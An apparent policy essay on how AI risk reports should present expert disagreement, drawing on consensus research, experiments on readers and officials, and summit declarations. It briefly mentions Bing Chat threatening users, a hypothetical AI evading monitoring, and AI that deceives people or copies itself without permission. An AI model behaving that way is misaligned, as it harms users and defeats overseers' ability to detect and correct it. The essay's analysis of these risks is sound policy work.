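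Committees may also speak with one voice for less respectable reasons. *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a blog post on a paper by Beatty, quotes two that he considers. Committees may believe that a single message is better for the public, much as parents hide their differences from their children. They may also worry that open quarrels could damage their status as experts. Neither reason helps a minister decide how much to spend.

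### False balance and "some experts"

The most specific objection to reporting disagreement is that it can create false balance. The usual example is a television debate between one climate scientist and one sceptic, which makes a small minority look like half the field. The AI report's wording on loss of control has the same two-sided form.

Suppose 97 experts out of 100 put the chance of the £100 billion loss at 0.1% and the other three put it at 30%. The mean is just under 1%, so the safeguard would save about £1 billion in expected losses, which is less than its price. A minister who reads "some experts" and "others" as two equal camps would get a mean of about 15% and buy the safeguard. False balance would then favour the people raising the alarm, whereas in the climate debate it usually favoured people who denied climate change.

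She doesn't need an exact count to avoid the mistake. Suppose the experts outside the worried group are split evenly between 0.1% and 5%, for an average of 2.55%. If w is the worried group's share, she should buy the safeguard when

30w + 2.55(1 − w) > 10,

which means when w is above about 27%. "Some experts" doesn't tell her which side of that line the field is on.

The report's use of "some" is defensible, because the word doesn't literally mean "half" and nobody has a reliable count of what AI researchers believe about loss of control. A count would not measure the evidence either, since 97 experts who have barely thought about a question may know less than three who have worked on it for years. But the report could state that no reliable count exists, and it could weigh the arguments itself, as its own rules allow. When it does neither, readers have to decide how much weight each view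 deserves. Experiments could test whether readers in fact assume the camps are equal in size.

### Manufactured doubt

Some disagreement is dishonest. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how industries and their allies cast doubt on the science of tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls this a "Deny and Delay Playbook". Its users promote biased research, then tell the media there isn't enough evidence to act yet.

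Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the topic removed and invite readers to guess the source, to show that the AI debate sounds like the earlier ones over tobacco and climate change. A cancer doctor testified about tobacco in 1965 that Congress should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Members of Congress complained in 2024 that a Californian AI bill had a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The quotations are hard to tell apart. But people who correctly point out that a risk lacks evidence would use similar words, so the resemblance doesn't show that the speakers are wrong, though it is a reason to check who they are and what they know.

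Casper and colleagues checked one article, in which 17 authors led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of the 17, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. A note was later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them.

Industry ties extend across the whole field of AI research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that AI firms use strategies comparable to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, such as funding academic research and controlling the data and computing power researchers need.

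Describing disagreement in reports creates a serious problem, because a company that opposes a safety law can then quote the sceptical camp from an official document without inventing anything. Dang proposes that dissenters sign their views so that readers can look up their interests. Attributing a view to "some experts" offers no such protection, because it names no one. Dang concedes that signing works only if special interests have not already captured the scientific community, and that some topics may need stronger protection.

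However, requiring agreement can help industries that manufacture doubt even more than publishing disagreement does. If governments act only on agreed findings, an industry can delay action by keeping just a few experts from agreeing. Manufactured dissent causes less delay when governments are willing to act while experts disagree. The history of tobacco and climate policy is therefore at least as strong an argument against making consensus a condition for action as it is against publishing dissent.

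### Evidence that nobody has gathered

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that requiring a high standard of evidence can prevent people from collecting that evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Outside researchers could not study the causes, so the incident added little to the evidence that policymakers were waiting for. Some effects are also harder to measure than others, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and engineers who looked only at its record would have called it safe.

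They conclude that governments should begin with policies that help people identify and study the risks. They list 15 such policies and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all adopt more of them. In the example, this means spending part of the £5 billion before deciding on the £10 billion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, so that policymakers do not have to wait for observed harm.

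Bommasani and his co-authors disagree with this less than the accusations suggest. They asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and they also wanted incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues object that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in either. The two sides disagree mainly about whether companies will supply the evidence voluntarily. Bommasani and Casper both contributed to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and ministers would have learned more from an account of this dispute than from the observation that experts differ on regulation.

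### When agreement is evidence of truth

A minister can reasonably trust a finding more if many experts support it, but how much more depends on whether they reached it independently. Suppose three experts each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and the minister starts out thinking yes and no equally likely. If the experts judge independently and all answer yes, the odds that they are right are 0.7³ to 0.3³, or 0.343 to 0.027, which is a probability of about 93%. If two of them copy the third, the probability that their unanimous answer is right is only 70%.

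Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation is better when it includes a minority that the others can't dismiss. They see a lack of unanimity as no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and argue that demanding unanimity makes the group's discussions worse and less transparent. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which the group adopts a position together and accurately reports who still disagrees.

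The Many Smiles Collaboration, which Dang describes, came close to this. It brought together 21 laboratories to test whether facial expressions influence emotions, and deliberately included both believers and critics. Members could publish a dissent alongside the main paper, but none did, because they could include their remaining disagreements in the main paper. Their agreement is good evidence because opponents took part and could easily have objected.

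The US National Institutes of Health offered a similar right between 1977 and 2013. Its expert panels produced more than 160 consensus reports on medical questions and only three minority reports. The panels may have nearly always agreed, or members may have found dissenting too awkward. Dang notes that scientific norms still push groups strongly towards consensus. Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, says such meetings aim for consensus "or at least the appearance of consensus". A minister who sees only the final text can't tell whether the experts agreed or only appeared to.

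By this standard, agreement among the 40 members of the UN's AI panel is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The panel may have had no sceptics about loss of control, and its founding resolution included no procedure for dissent.

### A conference and three formats

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants AI researchers to try for consensus anyway. He distinguishes producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best available synthesis and thinks it should stick to synthesis, because its writers already have enough to do. He thought nobody was doing the work of forming a consensus, though he wrote before the UN set up its panel.

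He proposes NeurIPS because researchers respect it and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. The conference could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that try to resolve disputes, and hold debates, surveying researchers before and after. One possible subject is whether laws should use computing power to decide which AI models they cover. Some researchers think this works well if regulators do it carefully, some think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures.

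Bommasani expects the objection that AI researchers are too divided, and has three answers:

- Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and reached consensus only through sustained effort.
- People who disagree about fundamentals can still find common ground, such as the need for better ways to measure AI systems.
- Experts can agree on where they are uncertain and on procedures for reducing the uncertainty.

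The comparison with climate science shows that early division need not last, but climate scientists had decades and a stable subject. The other two answers are more convincing, partly because they don't require researchers to agree about the danger, only to find something else they can agree on. Bommasani also admits that consensus can play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about these. For a minister, the surveys may be the most useful part of his plan, because they could show how many experts hold each view, which the phrase "some experts" leaves out, whether or not consensus followed.

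In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis written with Oxford researchers, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) ask how closely governments should be involved and compare three existing bodies.

| Body | What governments do | Main benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Approve the summary line by line | Findings pass directly into national and international policy | A report takes five to seven years |
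| IPBES, on biodiversity | Help set the scope and approve the summary in less detail | Authors can use more sources, including indigenous knowledge | Less consistent and less relevant to policy |
| UNSCEAR, on atomic radiation | Supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but approve nothing | Scientists keep control of the text | Depends on a fairly stable science and a committee of only 31 countries |

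They want a separate, independent report on advanced AI alongside an IPCC-style UN process because, when governments help to write a text, political interests are most likely to dilute it where uncertainty is greatest, for example when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. On this reasoning, forecasts belong in the independent report.

According to the Global Observatory, Costa Rica and Spain led an arduous negotiation over the terms of the UN panel. The General Assembly appoints the panel's scientists, and governments do not approve its text. The panel therefore most resembles the radiation committee, the model that Pouget and colleagues thought would suit AI less well.

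### Agreeing on the dispute

A middle position is that experts who can't agree on an answer can still agree on what they dispute, why, and what evidence would settle it. Their description of the disagreement is then an agreed finding.

A contributor to Big Think describes one way to produce an account of expert disagreement, called scientific mediation. Scientists from opposing sides first state what they agree on. For each remaining dispute, they must explain to each other's satisfaction why they disagree. They may find that their values lead them to interpret the same evidence differently, or that nobody has the relevant knowledge. This method is stricter than having a neutral writer summarise both positions, because each side can reject a poor account of its reasons.

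*Why They Disagree* (2025) gives some hope that this could work for AI. It analyses arguments that optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and finds that they differ mainly over causes and predictions, and less over moral questions. Evidence can in principle settle a prediction. But the analysis covers only what people said in public, and guests on a popular podcast may not represent the field.

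For the minister's three groups, such a finding might say that they differ mainly over whether monitoring would catch an AI system that tried to evade it, and that next year's trial will test this. Each group would also state how likely it thinks the monitoring is to fail. Suppose the 30% group expects failure with a probability of 50%, and the other two with a probability of 10%. The minister can then work out what each result would mean for her:

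- If the monitoring fails, the worried group deserves five times as much weight as either of the others. The mean rises to about 22%, and she buys the safeguard.
- If it succeeds, the mean falls to about 8.5%, and she doesn't.

The probability of a failure is (50 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 23%. Her expected cost is therefore 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 8.5, or roughly £8.9 billion, and the trial is worth up to £1.1 billion to her. That is much less than the £5 billion that certainty would be worth, but probably far more than a trial would cost.

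A trial that separates the groups this well would be hard to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, one of the best questions the participants found was likely to close only about one point of a 20-point gap by 2030. Report writers might have to admit that no quick test exists. The minister would still have three groups and a £10 billion price, but she would know that waiting a year was unlikely to help and that the case for buying depended on how far she trusted the most worried third.

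## Experiments on how readers respond to expert disagreement

The arguments for and against reporting disagreement depend heavily on guesses about readers. Stirling expects policymakers to use a description of a dispute well. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the AI report's panel, feared that a gloomy text would discourage them. Researchers can test these guesses by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and comparing their answers. Nobody appears to have done this with the AI report's passages. The nearest experiments are about gambles, official statistics, climate science and development aid.

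The experiments measure different things, so their results are easy to misread. A minister who learns that experts disagree may trust them less, change her own estimate of the risk, or change her mind about what to do, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, she could trust the experts less and still buy a safeguard, because she no longer believes the ones who told her not to worry.

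### Two experts who conflict and two who are unsure

People react differently when experts agree on a range than when each expert gives a different figure. For example, two advisers might both tell a minister that the chance of losing control of AI is between 10% and 50%, or one might say 10% and the other 50%. The minister could reasonably settle on 30% in either case.

In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) ran three studies comparing how people respond to "ambiguity", where sources agree on something vague, such as a range, and "conflict", where sources contradict each other. People generally preferred two ambiguous sources to two equally believable conflicting ones, and they found the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that a contradiction makes people suspect that somebody is untrustworthy. It also forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can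 agree with two sources who are both unsure.

In Smithson's experiments, people clearly avoided conflicting sources when the outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. If a bad outcome was very likely, they tended to prefer conflicting sources, perhaps because one of the sources then offered some hope. Conflicting sources lost credibility whether the outcome was good or bad. Since loss of control is a bad outcome, these results suggest that a minister may not mind reading that experts disagree about it, but that she will find the experts less credible.

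*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports a later experiment that complicates this. Participants chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. These were $5 and up to $120, according to a poster on what appears to be the same experiment (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023, *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*). The chance of winning was given either as a range, such as 25% to 75% (an ambiguous gamble), or as estimates from two sources, one of 25% and the other of 75% (a conflicting gamble). Participants treated the two kinds of gamble alike when the alternative was the certain payment. But when they had to choose directly between an ambiguous gamble and a conflicting one with the same numbers, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one.

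The researchers' explanation is that people who see conflicting estimates on their own read them as a range. A minister usually reads one report, not two versions side by side, so the result from people who saw only one version probably describes her better than the direct comparison does. Reading the estimates as a range is good for the experts' reputation, but it won't prompt her to look for the crux of the disagreement, so the report's writers probably have to tell her what it is.

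Experiments by Viscusi and by Cabantous and colleagues also found that people's best estimates of future outcomes were more pessimistic when sources contradicted each other than when they agreed on a range. People may feel they have to pick one of the two estimates and that the worse one is the prudent choice. If ministers do the same, describing the dispute over loss of control would increase their concern, which is the opposite of what critics of reporting disagreement usually expect.

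### Trust in the number and trust in the source

Giving a range around a number seems to do little harm to public trust, although experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will lose it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed the uncertainty in words instead of figures. On contested topics such as immigration and global warming, readers' prior attitudes did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

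*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people shown COVID-19 statistics. Adding a numerical range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but did not affect trust in the source.

These results support giving ministers ranges, but provide little evidence about how readers respond to the phrase "some experts". Participants read about facts such as current case numbers, which officials can in principle count, whereas loss of control lies in the future. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. They also tested only people in the UK and did not vary how contested a fact was.

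Two reviews of this research, Gustafson and Rice (2020) and the more recent *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, also separate disagreement from gaps in knowledge and margins of error. The reassuring experiments are about margins of error, so the AI report's writers can't rely on them to predict how readers will respond to a passage about disagreement between experts.

According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, Corbett and Durfee found that news stories mentioning disagreement among climate scientists made readers see the science as more uncertain, while stories that gave context for a finding made it seem less uncertain. Experiments on vaccines and climate change have generally found that people see contested facts as more uncertain, although one on nanotechnology found no meaningful change. Readers would be right to see the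 science of AI risk as uncertain, but the finding on context is a reason for reports to explain a dispute and not merely mention it.

### Small minorities and stated consensus

For *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) told 1,000 Americans about different levels of agreement among scientists on an environmental problem. Hearing about even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests that they had assumed scientists nearly all agreed.

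This is the strongest experimental evidence that describing disagreement makes a risk easier to ignore. If the same effect occurred with AI, accurately mentioning a few dissenters in a report could reduce support for a safeguard. But the experiment was a single survey in one country, and it measured what the public said they would support.

Many more researchers have tested the reverse, telling people that scientists agree. The largest international example is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), which had 10,527 participants. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither statement. Before the test, participants estimated on average that about 85% of scientists agreed on human-caused climate change,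 which was 12 percentage points too low.

The table shows the effects of the 97% message. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The last column converts d into the percentage of the control group that the average person who read the message would outrank, assuming answers follow a bell curve. If d is 0.47, that figure is 68%, compared with 50% if the message did nothing.

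| Outcome | Cohen's d (95% interval) | Share of control group below the average reader |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) | 68% |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10) | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 51% |

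Consensus messages taught people what scientists think, but changed their own beliefs only a little and hardly changed what they wanted governments to do. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found similarly small effects on attitudes, and one found no effect on support for action. Consensus messages might still increase support indirectly over time by changing beliefs, but the 27-country experiment could not test this.

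People might also be repeating the number they have just read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* checked this by assuming that every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please the researchers. Even then, the messages corrected people's perceptions. This makes the large effect more believable but doesn't change the size of the small ones.

The 88% message barely increased worry, support or belief in a crisis. This may be because people's estimates of that figure were already only four points too low. The researchers also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade people, since even slight dissent can weaken a message. If so, AI assessors would struggle to persuade readers with a consensus figure, because there is no sign that 88% of experts agree on how likely loss of control is. Even the much weaker claim in Field's survey, that technical researchers should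 be concerned about catastrophic risks, drew only 78% agreement.

Aklin and Urpelainen found that dissent lowered support, while the 27-country experiment found that stating a consensus hardly raised it. Both findings could be right if readers already assume that most scientists agree, because hearing about dissent would then surprise them more than hearing about a consensus.

Telling readers that experts agree changes their beliefs partly by raising their trust in those experts. *Learning from and about scientists* describes a survey experiment with 2,545 people in which agreement made climate scientists seem more credible, especially more skilled. This added credibility accounted for up to about 40% of the effect of consensus information on belief in human-caused climate change. The result fits Smithson's finding that contradictory sources lose credibility. It also means that some readers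 treat agreement as a sign of competence, whether or not the experts reached it independently.

Researchers on climate communication can reasonably count a rise in belief as a success, because the consensus is real and readers underestimate it. Assessors of AI risk should instead judge a report by whether it brings readers' beliefs closer to the evidence, which most of these experiments do not measure. For example, if a minister supports a safeguard because she wrongly thinks that all experts fear loss of control, an honest report should reduce her support.

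### How readers understand "likely"

An agreed finding can mislead too if readers misunderstand its wording. David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities they took the IPCC's likelihood words to mean. People generally gave figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

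The error can be large enough to affect a decision. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70%, instead of the IPCC's 90% or more, will think there is a 30% chance that the outcome won't happen, when the IPCC means 10% at most.

The AI report has no official scale for the words it uses to describe expert opinion. If ministers also read "implausible" and "likely" as closer to 50% than intended, the two camps will seem to disagree less than they do. Numbers would help, and van der Bles and colleagues' results suggest that they would reduce trust less than words do.

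### What officials do with evidence

Members of the public don't decide whether to buy safeguards, so experiments on officials deserve more weight. In the most detailed one, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and "policy practitioners", such as staff of development banks and aid agencies. Ministers often rely on briefings from people like these because they don't have time to read the research.

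Vivalt and Coville asked participants to predict how much a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment, by assigning probabilities to a range of possible effects. Participants then saw two hypothetical studies with results above or below their own prediction, and predicted the effect again. Some saw narrow confidence intervals, some saw wide ones and some saw none.

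This design shows how much weight, k, a person gave to the new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate).

Someone who ignores the studies has a k of 0, and someone who adopts their result has a k of 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining old beliefs with new evidence, k should be

variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of study result).

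Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 4. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, k should be 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and she should move to 3. If the study is less precise, with a standard deviation of 2, k should be 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and she should move only to 2.4.

Participants did not adjust this much for precision. They also gave more weight to good news. In one of the main analyses, k was 0.17 higher for studies that beat their expectations than for those that fell short. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six new studies, a typical participant would expect a gain of 4.5 points, while a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The participant's 95% interval would be 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 for the Bayesian, so she would be too optimistic and too confident.

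The data are noisy. Only 55% of the estimates of k fell between 0 and 1, where they should generally be, and the evidence that people neglect precision was statistically significant in only some analyses. Policymakers did not differ significantly from researchers in either bias, but they started out expecting larger benefits and feeling more certain than researchers did, despite knowing less about the programmes. An assessment team therefore can't assume that officials come to a report with an open mind.

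Readers differ in what they consider good news in an AI report. A minister who hopes that AI will boost the economy may give more weight to the experts who call loss of control implausible. In *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, by contrast, people who strongly believed in man-made climate change reacted more to unexpectedly bad news than to good news. The researchers warned that varied scientific evidence could therefore polarise a population. A report that describes two camps of experts gives both kinds of reader something to react to, so it could push worried and relaxed officials further apart.

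Vivalt and Coville also tested decisions. They asked 308 people to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out one randomly chosen person's allocation. When the studies of cash transfers had wide confidence intervals, people allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. This is encouraging for an assessment that reports gaps in the evidence, because most of the money that uncertainty moved went to research. However, research was one of only three options and, unlike a finance minister, participants could not keep the money.

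People responded more appropriately to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of equivalent confidence intervals. In a separate temperature-prediction task, adding the range containing the middle half of the data also helped by making people respond more to new information.

A study of climate policymakers comes closer to testing how to present disagreement. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people representing more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. More than half were negotiators, and eight led their delegations. The researchers asked them how much the planet would warm by 2100, then showed them what climate models projected.

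Bosetti and colleagues found that the policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs, but moved further towards the forecasts when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the overall statistical range. European MBA students started from similar beliefs but stayed closer to the models' forecasts. The format did not affect the students' responses, so an experiment on students alone would have missed the effect.

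This is the best evidence that showing officials separate estimates can make them take a forecast more seriously. It supports printing the distribution of experts' estimates of loss of control, which the AI report has never done. The comparison is limited because the separate estimates came from climate models, and officials may suspect experts, unlike models, of wanting research grants. The models also broadly agreed that the planet would warm, whereas AI experts do not agree even roughly on the chance of a catastrophe.

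In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested attitudes to unknown probabilities among 80 policymakers at the same conference and 189 students in a laboratory experiment. The policymakers generally preferred gambles with known odds to those with unknown odds. More quantitative sophistication did not change this preference, so briefing officials on statistics may not either.

It is hard to tell how this preference would affect a minister who reads about AI. She might pay for a safeguard to remove a risk with unknown odds. But if nobody knows whether the safeguard works, buying it is also a gamble with unknown odds, and she might prefer to spend the money on a hospital. The report's authors could influence which gamble she notices by how much they write about each.

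Some officials also act on what they read. *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, found that Brazilian mayors would pay to learn the results of studies. When the researchers told mayors that reminder letters to taxpayers are effective, their municipalities became about 10 percentage points more likely to send them. This is much more convincing evidence than a survey answer. But the finding was clear and the policy was cheap and simple, so the experiment shows what an agreed finding can do in very favourable conditions. It did not test how mayors would respond if told that experts disagreed about the letters.

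### From climate and the public to officials reading about AI

Researchers have so far used experiments on AI to study other questions. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which consensus messages indirectly increased support for AI research by making people think that scientists agreed, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. This suggests the mechanism found in climate research can work for AI, but the messages were about AI's benefits, and the experiments did not test disagreement over its risks.

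*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is closer to the subject. It surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. But nobody was randomly assigned to hear a different talk, and people who attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical of the public, let alone of ministers.

Without a direct test, the climate results are the main guide to how the public would respond, but they could mislead in either direction. Dissent reduced support most in Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment because people had assumed that scientists agreed. People who have watched famous AI researchers contradict each other on the news may not assume this, so a report of disagreement would surprise them less and reduce their support less.

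The politics of AI also differ from those of climate change. In *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, an experiment with 1,329 Americans in 2014, politicisation weakened the effect of a consensus statement on nearly all partisans. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and write that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue. An agreed finding on AI might therefore persuade people more easily now than after a few elections in which AI is a major issue.

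*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they think AI science has unintended consequences. If conflict between experts makes them less credible, as Smithson found, people who already doubt AI scientists may conclude that none of them are worth listening to. They could equally take the disagreement as a sign of honesty.

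The results for officials probably carry over to AI risk reports better than those for the public, since the same civil servant may read about school meals one year and AI the next. Officials' tendency to stick to prior beliefs should matter more for AI, because thinner evidence gives them less reason to change their minds. But development officials can correct a bad guess by looking up dozens of earlier programmes, and no such record exists for loss of control of AI.

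A direct experiment would be simple to design. Each official could read the 2025 passage on loss of control, the same passage with numbers and reasons added, or a sentence that all the authors had agreed on. Researchers would then ask the officials what share of experts they thought were in each camp, how much they trusted the experts, how likely they thought loss of control was, and how they would divide a budget among safeguards, research and other needs. Answers to the first question would also show whether "some experts" creates false balance.

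Recruiting enough officials is the hard part. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, researchers need roughly 16 / d² people in each of the groups they compare. The 27-country experiment found an effect of 0.47 on perceived consensus, which would require about 72 people per group to detect. Its largest effect on belief was 0.10, which would require 1,600. Vivalt and Coville had about 84 policymakers, and a comparison of two groups of 42 could reliably detect only effects above about 0.6. If each of the roughly 30 countries that nominate members of the AI report's panel recruited 50 officials, a comparison of two versions could detect effects of about 0.15.

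## What governments did with the reports

Nobody has run an experiment on whether reporting disagreement makes a report easier to ignore, but governments' responses to the three editions so far provide rough evidence. If it does, we would expect officials to use the agreed findings more than the disputed ones, and opponents of regulation to quote the disputes as a reason to wait.

### Press coverage

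In May 2024, the trade publication Computer Weekly covered the interim report under the headline *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The article opened with the lack of universal agreement among experts and gave large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control as examples of risks whose likelihood they disputed. It left out the report's "broad consensus" that AI at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, so a minister who read only this article would not have learned of that agreement. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, covered the same report with a headline about the pace of AI advances and the potential risks.

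Nobody quoted by Computer Weekly treated the disagreement as a reason for delay. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, expected the report to play a substantial role in discussions at the Seoul summit the following week. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University said "action by public leaders is needed" even though much remained unclear. But Donelan was unlikely to dismiss a report her own government had commissioned, and these quotations are little evidence of how readers who stood to lose from regulation reacted.

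Campaigners could leave out the disagreement too. A February 2025 column in the Taipei Times (2025) reported a complaint by Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, that the Paris summit should have addressed the security concerns in the new edition, "signed by more than 150 experts". The edition had 96 contributors, and describing it as signed, like a petition, made them sound more united than they had said they were. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), a university notice, also introduced the edition by describing the risks it covers.

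A year later, Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) took a different angle, leading with the "deeply uncertain" trajectory of AI. On loss of control, it reported that there was too little evidence to determine when or how AI would acquire the necessary capabilities. It thus described a lack of evidence where there had been a disagreement in 2024, much as the report's own summary did. The article still described the dispute among economists over jobs. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) was more urgent, opening with Bengio's view that AI risks once considered fantastical were becoming reality.

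Bengio's office, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, probably encouraged this change. Its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), lists six highlights, which cover capabilities, adoption, deepfakes, biological misuse, cyberattacks and safeguards. None mentions disagreement among experts. In the release, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed "a strong scientific evidence-base to take the right decisions today", but did not say which findings he meant or which decisions they would inform.

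These few articles can't represent the world's press, and the outlets have different readers. Still, the two Computer Weekly articles suggest that reporters sometimes emphasize what the document emphasizes. The report's writers may therefore have some control over whether their disagreement becomes the headline.

### Three summit declarations

Governments received the interim report more warmly than the other two editions, although its summary openly reported disagreement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces what governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU noted the publication of the interim report and promised to work together on future reports of this kind. Leaders of ten countries and the EU went further, affirming their intention to use assessments such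 as this one "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate".

The ministers also took a position on loss of control, the most disputed risk. They recognised that AI able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, could pose severe risks. They wanted more data but also acknowledged the need to prevent such systems from being misused or misaligned. The report they had showed that experts disagreed about this risk, and they did not use the disagreement as a reason to wait. Saying "could" made it easier for them to take a position because it did not commit anyone to a probability.

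The interim report deserves only limited credit for this. It came out the week before the summit, when diplomats had presumably already negotiated most of the wording. Governments had also warned of "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

Ministers in Seoul also planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from an AI model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) mentions neither the thresholds nor the safety report, whose first full edition had come out the month before. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", and reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel that had not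 yet been set up.

The summit declaration's omission of the report was not a last-minute change. Transformer's *Leaked* describes a draft dated 30 January, nearly two weeks before the summit, that "barely mentions AI risks". Britain and the United States then refused to sign the final text, and neither based its refusal on scientific disagreement. A British spokesperson told reporters that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance", while the United States warned that regulation could slow innovation.

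A year later, the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi produced a declaration that does not mention the safety report either. Eighty-seven countries have endorsed it. Its two short paragraphs on security recommend voluntary measures led by industry. Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from 10 February, contains the main security paragraph word for word. The second edition of the report came out on 3 February, so delegates had at most a week to use it before that draft.

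| Edition | Loss of control in the report's summary | Next summit | Use in the summit's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Experts disagree about plausibility, timing and how hard it would be to prevent | Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers note it; leaders intend to use such assessments to guide policy |
| January 2025 | Three positions among experts | Paris, February 2025 | None |
| February 2026 | No mention of what experts believe | New Delhi, February 2026 | None |

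The interim version did best with governments and the 2026 edition did worst, the opposite of what should have happened if reported disagreement were the main reason governments ignored the report. This does not show that describing disagreement helps, because governments changed their priorities between the summits, and an edition full of agreed findings would have faced the same change. Brookings (2026) describes New Delhi as a shift in the global agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development.

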